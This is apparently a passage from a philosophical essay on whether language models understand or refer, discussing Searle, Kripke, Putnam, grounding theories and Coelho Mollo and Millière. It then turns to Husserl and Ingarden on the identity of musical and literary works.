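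Experience alone also seems unable to explain meaning in the way these philosophers want. Anna still believes that there is no largest prime while she is asleep. They usually answer that her belief consists in a readiness to have certain conscious thoughts, but then it depends partly on her dispositions. Kripke raised the more serious difficulty that even if meaning addition came with a special feeling, like a particular sort of headache, the feeling would not make 125 the right answer rather than 5. A defender can say that understanding is nothing like a headache and has its content built in. This is Feser's answer to Kripke with "conscious" in place of "immaterial", and it also leaves unexplained how understanding has that content.

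In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023), Christoph Durt, Tom Froese and Thomas Fuchs applied ideas from this tradition to language models. They accept that the models pick up some aspects of meaning, because much of what words mean is embedded in common patterns of use, and a model trained on enough text can reproduce the statistical outline of those patterns. They conclude that a fluent model has captured public habits of language, including clichés, but has not modelled anybody's mind. In people, by contrast, conscious experience interacts with the patterns and keeps rearranging them.

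Language models acquire words from other people's usage, which gives another explanation of their fluency and so weakens the inference from fluent text to experience. It is a less convincing argument that models lack content, because children also acquire words this way. Training that rewards checkable answers complicates the explanation, since it can favour a correct answer over a common one.

### Metabolism and sampling

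Spaemann thought that only a living thing has something at stake. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, give a version of this idea without his theology. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops. Hunger and pain therefore matter to an animal in a way that no sensor reading matters to a robot, whose designers decide what its signals are for. Bishop and Nasuto call robots with sensors and motors but no metabolism of this kind "tin-can" robots, and argue that better sensors will not help. Their claim is mainly about consciousness, and they leave open the possibility that an artificial system could be conscious.

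Bishop and Nasuto also cite an experiment in which a culture of living rat neurons controlled a small mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but the system showed no sign of understanding or of acting on its own account. They conclude that living tissue is not enough without the organisation of a whole body. The experiment is too weak to support this conclusion, because a dish of neurons also lacks nearly all the structure of a rat's brain, and so a functionalist would have predicted the same result.

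A bacterium has a metabolism and can die, but it doesn't understand Chinese. Metabolism might explain why anything matters to an organism, but thinking about restaurants requires some further ability. If that ability comes from the organisation of the nervous system, Bishop and Nasuto still have to show why the same organisation without a metabolism would have no content at all.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, approaches the subject through moral responsibility. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently a second time, which can look like a change of mind. Keshet argues that this randomness is not choice, because an agent who chooses treats the action as its own and can answer for it, and this requires states that mean something to the agent itself.

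Keshet is right that rolling dice is not choosing, but this does not count against language models in particular. The random step is optional, since a program can always take the most probable piece, and synapses in the brain also release their chemicals partly at random. Sampling is one low-level step, and nobody would look for a person's reasons at that level either. The argument therefore rests on Keshet's claim that models have only derived intentionality, which he supports by appealing to Searle and the symbol grounding problem. His claim that training never uses a model's own samples is true of learning to predict text, but later training commonly scores answers that the model has produced.

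### The intentional stance and functionalism

Dennett starts from how we predict behaviour. We can sometimes predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from what it was designed to do. Neither is practical for a chess computer during a game, so we ask what a player who knows the rules and wants to win would do. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail this way really has beliefs, and there is no deeper fact about whether they are original. Because the patterns that make the predictions succeed are real, he doesn't consider beliefs fictions.

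Searle found the consequences absurd. If a thermostat has beliefs, he wrote, then "the mind is everywhere", and a theory of the mind can no longer distinguish minds from livers. Dennett can reply that attributing beliefs adds a great deal to our understanding of a person but almost nothing to our understanding of a thermostat, which can be right or wrong about only one thing. *AI and World Models* (2026) objects that people attribute thoughts and feelings to anything that can hold a partly sensible conversation. That is a good reason to distrust first impressions of chatbots, but Dennett's test is whether such attributions keep giving correct predictions, and first impressions often fail it.

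The American philosopher Ned Block raised a better objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that only looks up stored replies, with one for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would behave like an intelligent speaker, but it seems to have no more intelligence than a jukebox. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that for conversations of a hundred words, with a vocabulary of ten thousand, the machine would need 10^400 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. So no actual machine that talks well works this way, but Block's example still shows that what happens inside something matters to whether we call it intelligent.

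Functionalists agree. They define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Block's machine fails because nothing in it plays the role of remembering the hamburger or inferring that the man left hungry. A network might have states that play these roles, and so might the Chinese room. Chalmers says the room contains two causal organisations, one in the man's brain and another among the marks on paper that he moves about. If minds depend on organisation, we should expect two minds, and the man's ignorance of Chinese is evidence about only one of them.

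The usual argument for functionalism is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace Anna's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. She goes on talking and proving theorems as before. If her understanding disappeared, she would never say or do anything different. Searle thought this strange result was possible. But the thought experiment proves less about meaning than about consciousness, because Anna's replaced brain keeps her history and surroundings, while a copy built from scratch might not have thoughts with the same contents.

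Choi offers a test of knowledge that does not mention minds. A system *knows* a domain if a mechanism of fixed size can produce correct and independent answers over an unlimited range of questions. Searle's rule book must contain such mechanisms, because Chinese speakers can ask for the product of any two numbers and no finite book can list every product. By this standard, an adding machine with eight wheels doesn't know addition, since longer numbers would require more wheels.

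Choi leaves the origin of intentionality to another paper, but argues that the intelligence is in the rule book and no longer depends on its author. Somebody had to understand Chinese to write the book, but it answers questions that its author never considered, and we don't say that a student merely follows her teacher's instructions. This is a good point about abilities, since a student's abilities are her own even though she learned them from a teacher. The same point would be harder to make about intentionality, as the drinks machine in Panama shows.

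Choi presents this as refuting Searle's premise that syntax does not suffice for contents, at least wherever correctness can be specified. But Choi also writes that "the arrangement plus the domain constitutes meaning; neither alone does." On that account, something besides the arrangement of symbols must determine which answers are correct, which is close to Searle's premise. Choi and Searle mainly disagree about whether that something must be conscious or biological.

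### A machine that talks like a competent speaker

Suppose that for years a machine discusses any subject in Chinese as well as an educated native speaker, and corrects its own mistakes. The views differ about what else must be true for the machine to understand.

| View | What it implies about the machine |
|---|---|
| Searle's biological view | It may understand nothing. If it does understand, the reason is that its hardware has powers equal to the brain's, and not that it runs the right program |
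| Phenomenal intentionality | It understands only if it is conscious. Otherwise its words have only the meaning that readers give them |
| Metabolic accounts | However well it talks, nothing matters to it unless it maintains itself as living things do |
| Dennett's intentional stance | It understands to the extent that treating it as a believer goes on predicting what it does, including in unusual situations |
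| Functionalism | It understands if its internal states play the right causal roles, so researchers have to look inside |
| Choi's criterion | It knows those subjects in which a mechanism of fixed size would go on giving correct answers without limit |

The last three views could be wrong about a particular machine in ways that researchers can check. Predictions might fail on unfamiliar questions, or the causal roles might be missing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses "functional understanding" to mean roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, and says that language models have a good deal of it but lack human-like understanding. On the biological and phenomenal views, neither the machine's conversation nor an account of its program could settle whether it understands. Researchers would first have to find out what gives brains their powers,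 or what makes anything conscious.

Searle admitted that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to it. He would withdraw the attribution on learning that a formal program explained its behaviour. But if neuroscientists one day explained everything Anna says by the firing of her neurons, he would conclude that her neurons were how she understood things, not that she had never understood anything. To treat the robot differently, he needs to know that its mechanism is the wrong kind, not just that it has one.

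## The name "Peano" in a chatbot's answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who proved that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that no workable set of axioms yields every truth about the whole numbers), and it answers "Peano". Kurt Gödel proved this in 1931, so the answer is a false claim about Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician, but only if the name refers to him. If the name refers to nobody, the answer isn't false, and only a reader who trusts it has a false belief about Peano.

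The question of whether "Peano" in a chatbot's answer refers to the man is narrower than Searle's question about understanding. Many philosophers also think that what a name refers to depends surprisingly little on what goes on inside the speaker.

### Twin Earth and the chain of names

The only thing many people believe about Peano is that he discovered the axioms for the whole numbers that carry his name. In lectures in 1970, Kripke pointed out that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. When these people say "Peano", they are still talking about Peano, but they have a false belief about him. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, they would be talking about Dedekind. Kripke's explanation was that people gave a child the name, and it then passed from speaker to speaker down to the present. Someone at the end of this chain can refer to Peano without being able to describe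 or recognise him.

Putnam's best-known example, from 1975, is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H2O but a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, an Englishman and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same experiences and, if we ignore the water in their brains, the same brain states. Yet the Englishman's word "water" referred to H2O, and his double's referred to XYZ. If a traveller had brought a glass of XYZ to London and the Englishman had called it water, he would have been mistaken. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". He also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart.

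Externalism is the view that what a word or thought refers to depends partly on history and surroundings outside the thinker. If it is correct, neither a brain nor a computer's weights alone can contain everything that connects the name "Peano" to the man. The example of the drinks machine in Panama illustrates the same point.

Husserl and Spaemann made different claims from Putnam and Kripke. Husserl held that a theorem has no place or date. Putnam and Kripke rely on facts that do have places and dates, such as what flowed in English rivers and whom a family in Piedmont named Giuseppe in 1858, and a materialist can accept all of them. Spaemann said that the contents of thoughts have no counterpart in the brain. An externalist expects the Englishman's brain to differ between thinking of water and thinking of gin, and claims only that this difference does not settle which clear liquid he has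 in mind.

Putnam's example is also a problem for Frege, who thought that we refer to things by grasping something abstract. If the two men are in the same state of mind, they presumably grasp the same thing, but they refer to different liquids. A follower of Frege can answer that they grasp different thoughts, but then grasping a thought also depends partly on something outside the head.

### The octopus

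In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text could not learn what the text means. They took meaning to be a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. In their example, two people on neighbouring islands send each other messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it knows no English and has never encountered the things they discuss. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself. Bender and Koller expected it to manage small talk but fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult.

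Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. This doesn't quite refute the prediction about the octopus, because the octopus had overheard only two people, while a language model's training text includes many descriptions of catapults. But it does mean that nobody can count on a system trained on text to fail such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story with an octopus that replies so well that the islanders never notice the change. That leaves the intuition that its signals mean nothing because it has had no contact with coconuts. Kripke's account gives us a reason to distrust that intuition, since it allows us to refer to Peano even though hardly anyone now alive can have met him.

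### Luke and the linguistic community

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen used externalism to defend language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They imagine Luke, who has never heard of Peano until he reads a one-sentence article falsely stating that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats the sentence to someone else. His only belief about Peano is false, and he could not pick him out from other mathematicians. Even so, he has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people who used it that way.

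A language model also gets its words from people. The strings it trains on have a history of use that leads back to the things people were talking about. So if a model counts as part of a linguistic community, its "Peano" refers to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen are cautious about whether it does count, because they think a member may need some slight intention to go along with the community's usage, and they know of no clear argument that models can or can't have such an intention.

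Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that history alone cannot determine what a word refers to. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, which never existed on Earth, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen, which was present every time anyone pointed at water. Ostertag considers whether ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, but chemists have no single strict use of "water". A chemist who wants a warm water bath and a chemist who is measuring isotopes use the word for different things.

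This is a gap in an account of how "water" first came to refer to something. It matters less for language models, because "water" meant water and not oxygen long before anyone trained one. Whatever fixed that meaning presumably included how people drink, wash and correct each other, and a model only has to inherit the result. Ostertag's other objection is about this inheritance, and it is more serious. Kripke said that someone who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Ostertag sees no barrier in principle to models' words referring if models can have such intentions or if speakers don't need them, but he doubts that either is true.

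### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, turn the point about intentions into an argument:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models cannot have these attitudes.
3. So what language models produce is meaningless.

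Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about. Pronouns work similarly. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" has several readings, depending on who was wearing whose glasses, and only the speaker's intention determines which is meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any series of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages. On their view, speakers don't have to think about any of this. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal, rather than of the equipment, leads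 her to say "bat".

They give several reasons for the second premise. The pieces a program cuts text into are often not words, or even meaningful parts of words. The model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers, or vector, whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it indicates that its numbers stand for language. And because the model is trained to predict the next piece of text, any beliefs it has would be about which pieces follow which.

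The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step of processing. As Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, the network then adjusts each word's vector to its context, so "play" is represented differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". A model has different activations when it writes about bats in a cave than when it writes about cricket, and the difference affects what it writes next. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention is a link between an internal representation and behaviour. Models have internal states linked to behaviour, so the dispute is about whether those states represent anything.

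The point about proteins proves too much, because it applies to brains as well. A cell in the part of the brain that processes speech receives chemicals from other cells, and those chemicals don't indicate whether the signal began in an ear or an eye. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also treat the later stages of training as more prediction, but a model rewarded for a correct answer need not be reproducing any text it has seen.

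### Does every speaker need the intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise against externalists with an example of Kripke's. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer using it to refer to the emperor. This example shows that an intention can break the chain, but it doesn't follow that every link needs one to hold. Perhaps a name keeps its reference when someone passes it on, unless something changes it. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch have argued that reference does not require deference to other speakers, which would make the missing intention unnecessary. Ambiguous words are an exception because something has to select their meaning, but a model could have an internal state that does this.

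Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a system's word denotes whatever was the dominant source of the information the system received with that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer dominates the training text, then on this proposal, when a bank's chatbot gives a customer called Muhammad his credit score, the name in its answer denotes the boxer. The reply succeeds against the proposal as stated, which mentions only training. But the proposal is easy to repair, because the text the model is processing includes the customer's file, and the name in the answer comes from that file.

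Another reply compares a model with a photocopier. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, even though the copier intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's sentences get their meaning from its training text in a similar way, though most of the sentences are new. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an imaginary language, English\*, which has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If texts in the two languages had the same statistics, training on either would produce the same weights, so the model is not sensitive to meaning.

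This is correct about the weights, but the same is true of brains in Putnam's Twin Earth example. Putnam's Englishman and his double had the same brain states while their words referred to different things, and nobody concludes that both were talking nonsense. An externalist will say that a model trained on English\* produces sentences of English\*.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves think a model's answers have only "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. They compare the answers to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like a sentence. The comparison leaves out why people consult chatbots. A trail that spelled out "a bat is a mammal" would give nobody a reason to believe it, but a chatbot's answer often does, because the answer would probably have been different if zoologists had written something else.

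In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), the British philosopher Jumbly Grindrod asks what it takes for words to have meaning, whereas earlier defenders of the models had asked whether the models meet the conditions for having thoughts. One of the theories he uses is Millikan's, which holds that words have functions much as hearts do. People kept reproducing the name "Peano" because it helped speakers direct hearers' attention to Peano, so that is its function. A new occurrence has the same function if it descends from earlier ones by copying, whatever the copier has in mind. A model writes "Peano" because it was trained on earlier uses, so its "Peano" has that function too.

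The obvious objection is that Millikan's theory of words gives the model no mental states, because a word can do its job on a page without a belief behind it. Grindrod can accept this, since he argues that failing to meet the conditions for thought would not make models' words meaningless. But it does mean we can't conclude that a chatbot has thoughts about Peano just because its sentences are about him. The theory also allows for the chatbot's mistake, since a name can direct readers to the right man even in a false sentence.

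### Five kinds of grounding

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every string of symbols would lead to more strings, and the learner would never get from the symbols to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for language models the vector grounding problem, because these models compute with vectors instead of symbols. They also point out that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things:

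| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with something in the world | "Dog" with dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word with stored perceptions and movements | "Dog" with how dogs look and how it feels to stroke one |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Dog" with "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use with another's | Two people making sure they mean the same dog |
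| Epistemic | A word with stored information | "Dog" with the entry for dogs in a database |

Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a stored image of a dog is just another representation, and something must still make it an image *of* dogs. They conclude that only referential grounding addresses the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

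Coelho Mollo and Millière explain referential grounding by applying teleosemantics to the states inside a network. To be grounded, a state must carry information about something and have the function of doing so. Grindrod applies teleosemantics to words instead.

The requirement about information is easy to meet. People write about the world they live in, so their writing contains a great deal of information about it. A chatbot gets this information indirectly, as people often do. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it.

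The harder requirement is function, since the immediate task in early training is only to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns later training, when developers reward accurate answers. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model get facts right, then its function is to track those facts, and it misrepresents them when it gets them wrong. A critic could say that the people who rate the answers reward whatever they believe, whether or not it is true. If they all shared Luke's belief about Peano, training would favour his mistake. That is true, but teachers also reward what they believe, and we don't conclude that their pupils' thoughts are only about teachers' opinions.

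Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone is sometimes enough. Their example is a network trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. It was never given the rules or shown a board. Researchers found directions in its activations that tracked whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When they changed a disc's owner in the activations, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. However, the position on an Othello board follows from the list of moves, so someone could say these states summarise the list rather than represent a board. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that games are special because their rules are exact, and ordinary text has few such rules.

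Suppose a program fills a new network with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained model exactly. The two networks would give the same answers to every question, but on their view the states of the accidental one would refer to nothing, because they have no history. An ordinary copy of the trained model's file is different, since its weights result from the training. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this result and add that even a little further training would begin to give the accidental network functions. Anyone who finds the result unbelievable has a reason to doubt theories that rely on history, but the same doubt would apply to such theories when they are about people.

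### Inherited, borrowed or avoided

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. In the first, the person finds relevant texts and interprets them. In the second, she writes a prompt and interprets the model's output. People also have direct experience of the world, which has no counterpart on the model's route. Floridi and his colleagues conclude that models exploit content people have already grounded.

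Their framework also yields a definition of hallucination, the usual term for a model's fabrications. An answer is a hallucination if it leads to a claim that an ideally well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable sources. The answer about Peano meets this definition, and a true answer could too if nothing available supported it.

The definition is useful, but the framework cannot show that a model's output has no meaning of its own, because it starts from the assumption that the user interprets the output. The user also cannot draw on direct experience of Peano, whom they know about only from texts. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that models depend on people for their connection to the world, but deny that this makes the meaning borrowed, because how a state came to have a meaning is a separate matter from whether it has one. The disagreement is therefore partly about what should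 count as a solution.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks that both sides oversimplify reference as a line from one word to one thing. We can't inspect another person's mental link to Paris, so we judge whether they refer to it by how they use the name, whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and how they respond to correction. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, which models lack. But people's use of a name leaves traces in text, and training turns these into numerical relations that guide what a model writes. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on language.

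The profile account describes well how we find out what somebody is referring to, and it fills a gap in externalism, which doesn't explain how an inherited name guides behaviour. It has trouble explaining what makes a name refer, because Luke has almost no profile for Peano and still refers to him. Someone whose beliefs about "Peano" all happened to fit Dedekind would have a rich profile and still be talking about Peano. A profile seems to measure how competently someone uses a name.

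### Images, tools and outcomes

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images are neither necessary nor sufficient to give a language model the contact with the world that it lacks, although people often assume that a camera would provide it. A model trained on photographs might represent only patterns of pixels, and it receives the photographs second-hand, from the people who took them. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't help either if the model only translates instructions into commands that a separate system carries out.

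In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer robot systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's own position and its movements. Some internal states survive this training because they help the robot bring about a particular result. If a state helps a gripper close on a cup, its success depends on where the cup is, not on anyone's description of it. Training a model on whether its computer code runs is similar, because the test result doesn't depend on what a rater believes. This answers the worry about raters for cups and code, but not for Peano, who died in 1932 and whom a robot could learn about only through documents, as a historian does.

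Tools help in a different way, by giving a chatbot a new and much shorter connection to the records about Peano. If it looks him up in a library catalogue before answering, it can correct an error left over from training. But it is then less clear what refers to Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, to one component of the larger system, or to the whole cycle of searching and answering. They also suggest that a model trained so differently from us may track features of the world that match none of our concepts. The word "Peano" in its answer could then have its ordinary reference while the states that produced it represented something we have no word for.

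### What the word means and what the chatbot understands

The chatbot's word, its internal states and its understanding therefore need different evidence. The evidence for the word is historical. The chatbot got the name from people who used it for Peano, and the name wasn't diverted to something else along the way, as it was in the aardvark example. On Kripke's picture without the extra intention, or on Grindrod's use of Millikan, that is enough to make the chatbot's answer a false claim about Peano. The case for this is better than the case against it, mainly because if the answer isn't about Peano, it is hard to explain why such answers carry information at all.

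Researchers need experiments to find out what a model's internal states represent. They could look for a state that occurs both with the name "Peano" and with descriptions of him that don't use the name. They could then replace it with the corresponding state for Gödel and see whether the birthplace the model gives changes from Piedmont to Brno. If it did, the state would function at least partly as a representation of Peano, whether or not the model ever printed his name. Researchers would still have to examine how the model was trained to determine whether the state was about the man or only about a cluster of texts.

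Neither finding would establish understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is good for if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. One answer is that it makes error possible, because a sentence that refers to Peano can be false about him. That kind of error requires little understanding, since Luke's sentence is false about Peano and Luke understands very little of it. Twin Earth shows that reference can also differ when understanding is the same, since the Englishman and his double understand "water" equally well but refer to different liquids.

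Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without having a mind. In a comment on their post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how such a system differs from an industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also choose because those states guide successful behaviour. On their theory, the difference may be mostly one of richness. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that because they don't claim that content is rare or amounts to thought.

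Conversation is better evidence of understanding than a single name. Cappelen and Dever observe that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, soon stops seeming to mean what it says, while language models continue to give that impression. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. A more useful test would be to question the chatbot about its mistake over Peano. If someone mentions that the proof dates from 1931, the chatbot could notice that Peano was an old man by then, recall that the theorem applies to systems containing his axioms, and withdraw its answer for those reasons. Luke could do none of this, so a chatbot that did it reliably with unfamiliar examples would understand the sentence better than he does, at least by a functionalist's standard.

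## A sonata and a machine-written poem

Spaemann listed a Mozart string quartet, Michelangelo's *Pietà Rondanini* and the infinitesimal calculus among the things that nobody could read off a brain. The three are not much alike. The *Pietà* is a block of marble in Milan that someone could break. Nobody could break the quartet, but Mozart had to compose it, and musicians still disagree about how to play it. The theorems of calculus would be true even if Newton and Leibniz had never lived.

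### The Kreutzer Sonata and its performances

In *Formal and Transcendental Logic* (1929), Husserl compares a piece of music with an etching, which exists in the world only as prints, although we see the same picture in all of them. *Irreality of a Work of Music in Phenomenological Aesthetics* (Stratilková, 2010) quotes the passage, in which Husserl distinguishes Beethoven's Kreutzer Sonata from its reproductions in the same way. The sonata consists of notes, but it is "an ideal unity", and so is every part of it. It opens with slow chords for the violin alone. At a concert, the first chord lasts a few seconds, comes from one side of the stage and may be slightly out of tune. The chord in the sonata has no location, and there is only one of it, although thousands of violinists have played it. *The ideality of linguistic phenomena* (Husserl, 2001) makes the same point about novels, in which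 a sentence occurs once, however many people read it aloud.

Husserl's posthumous *Experience and Judgment* uses the word "irreal" for whatever can occur in different things as identical and not merely similar. Two ripe tomatoes each have their own redness, and we form the general idea of red by comparing such things. But Husserl says that two copies of Goethe's *Faust* have one and the same *Faust* as their meaning. This is close to saying that the copies carry the meaning as a card carries a recipe, and it leaves the same question of what makes the ink carry that meaning.

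Husserl thought that even a painting by Raphael could in principle be repeated, though nobody may ever make a good enough copy. On this view, a perfect copy of the *Pietà* would be the same work. Many visitors to Milan would disagree, because they came to see the marble Michelangelo carved.

Husserl also distinguishes free idealities from bound ones. A theorem is free because it is not tied to any place or period, and anyone could think it again. A country's constitution is bound to a particular people. A foreign historian can understand it, but only citizens can adopt it as their own will. Husserl says bound idealities may be "earth-bound" or "Mars-bound". He also says that cultural creations are not always free, though he doesn't explicitly class sonatas as bound. The Kreutzer Sonata seems to be bound, like the constitution, because it depends on instruments, scales and habits of listening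 that people developed in one part of the world.

### Ingarden on Chopin and *Hamlet*

Husserl's student Roman Ingarden thought it was a mistake to call a sonata an ideal object. In *The Work of Music and the Problem of Its Identity*, Ingarden (1986) asks where Chopin's B minor Sonata is when nobody is playing it. It is not a performance, because a performance happens at a particular time and place and can't be repeated. Nor is it anybody's experience, since Chopin is dead and nobody is listening. But it can't be an ideal object like those mathematicians are supposed to study, because such objects have no beginning and Chopin composed the sonata in the 1840s.

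A sceptic could say that there is no sonata, only performances and people's experiences of them. Ingarden replies that we would then have to give up many judgments that seem true, such as that the sonata has a certain number of movements, or that one pianist played it more faithfully than another. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the sceptic can say that the more faithful pianist followed Chopin's manuscript more closely, which compares a performance with marks on paper and doesn't mention a separate sonata. But the sceptic then has to explain how a performance can follow a manuscript when it doesn't look or sound anything like one.

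Cajthaml summarises a similar argument that Ingarden made about literature. If *Hamlet* consisted of Shakespeare's experiences, nobody else could encounter it. If it consisted of readers' experiences, each new reading would create another *Hamlet*. But if it were strictly ideal, Shakespeare would not have made it and could not have changed it while writing. The argument about readers resembles Frege's point that there is no "my Pythagorean theorem" for you to disagree with, since two people who disagree about whether Hamlet is really mad must be disagreeing about the same play.

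Ingarden concluded that works of art have their own way of existing. They owe their existence to conscious acts but are not parts of those acts. He explained words in the same way. A sound has a meaning only because a conscious act gave it one, and afterwards the meaning is independent of that act.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that Chopin discovered a pattern of notes that had always been possible. Philosophers call this view musical Platonism, and Buch (2012), in *Relire Ingarden*, finds that the debate about it has much in common with Ingarden's quarrel with Husserl. Another way is to compare a sonata with a law. A law begins when a parliament passes it, stays in force while the members sleep and is not the same thing as any printed copy. Yet hardly anyone thinks it needs an immaterial mind to sustain it. What legislators, judges and citizens do seems to be enough. If composers,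 players and listeners sustain a sonata in a similar way, Ingarden is right that it is neither a physical object nor an experience, but this gives materialists little reason to worry.

### One performance, several scores

Ross uses music to support his claim that no physical process has one exact content. He compares the content of a thought to a score, and the physical process to the sounds of a performance. If a trained listener writes down an orchestral work by ear, several scores will fit the sounds equally well. For example, a short sound followed by silence could be a long note cut short or a short note followed by a rest. Ross adds that measuring the sounds more exactly makes the ambiguity worse. If a violinist reaches a high note a twentieth of a second late, the listener has to decide whether the composer wrote a late note or the violinist played an ordinary one late.

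One score also fits many performances that differ in speed, loudness and tone. Ross concludes that sounds and scores do not determine each other, and that brain states and thoughts don't either.

Much of this shows only that notation is conventional. A publisher can reprint a slow movement with every note value halved and the tempo mark adjusted, and it is still the same movement, just as 12 and XII are the same number. Ross partly concedes this when he says the sounds do not determine a unique score "except by convention". For his argument, two scores count as rivals only if they specify different music.

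Six equal notes can form two groups of three or three groups of two, and listeners hear these as different rhythms. If a pianist plays the notes without any accent, a recording fits both rhythms. Her sheet music, the way she counts and how she would continue determine which one she is playing. None of these is in the recording, but none is obviously non-physical. The argument therefore has the same gap as Ross's argument about addition.

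One score fits many performances, so a sonata is not any one of them. This doesn't show that the sonata is non-physical in a way that matters for minds, since one recipe also fits many cakes. Music is also a poor model for Ross's view of thought. Ingarden pointed out that a score leaves gaps, which each performance fills in its own way, so the work is less definite than any performance of it. Ross wanted an example of content that is *more* definite in form than anything physical.

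### What sonatas and proofs do not share

Popper put both sonatas and proofs in his World 3, and both have authors and dates. But if somebody else had found Kempe's argument about map colouring in 1879, with the same mistake in it, it would have been the same proof. Works of art are different, as the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges suggested in a 1939 story. A modern Frenchman, Pierre Menard, sets out to write passages that match *Don Quixote* word for word, without copying them. The narrator prefers Menard's version and notes that its Spanish is archaic and affected, whereas Cervantes wrote the ordinary Spanish of his time. The story is a joke about critics, but the remark about style is correct. Whether a sentence is old-fashioned depends on when it was written, so two texts with the same words can differ as literature.

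Art also has no test of validity. Heawood showed that Kempe's proof was wrong by drawing a map, and it didn't matter what Kempe had meant. In the first movement of Beethoven's Hammerklavier Sonata, the early editions lack a natural sign before certain notes, which makes them A sharps. Many editors think Beethoven forgot the sign and wanted A naturals. They can look at his habits and the surrounding harmony, but they cannot calculate the answer. If his lost manuscript turned up and settled the matter, a pianist who still preferred the other note would be unfaithful to Beethoven but would not have made a mistake like Kempe's.

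The argument that content is independent of what anyone thinks is therefore much stronger for theorems than for works of art. A poem's meaning seems to depend on people, and critics have long disagreed about whether it depends on the author or the readers.

### A poem on a beach

In "Against Theory" (1982), the American critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's poem "A slumber did my spirit seal" written in the sand. She reads it without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza behind. Knapp and Michaels say that if she decides the marks are an accident of erosion, she will conclude that they only look like words. If scientists then surface in a submarine and celebrate the success of their experiment, the marks have an author after all, and so they are words.

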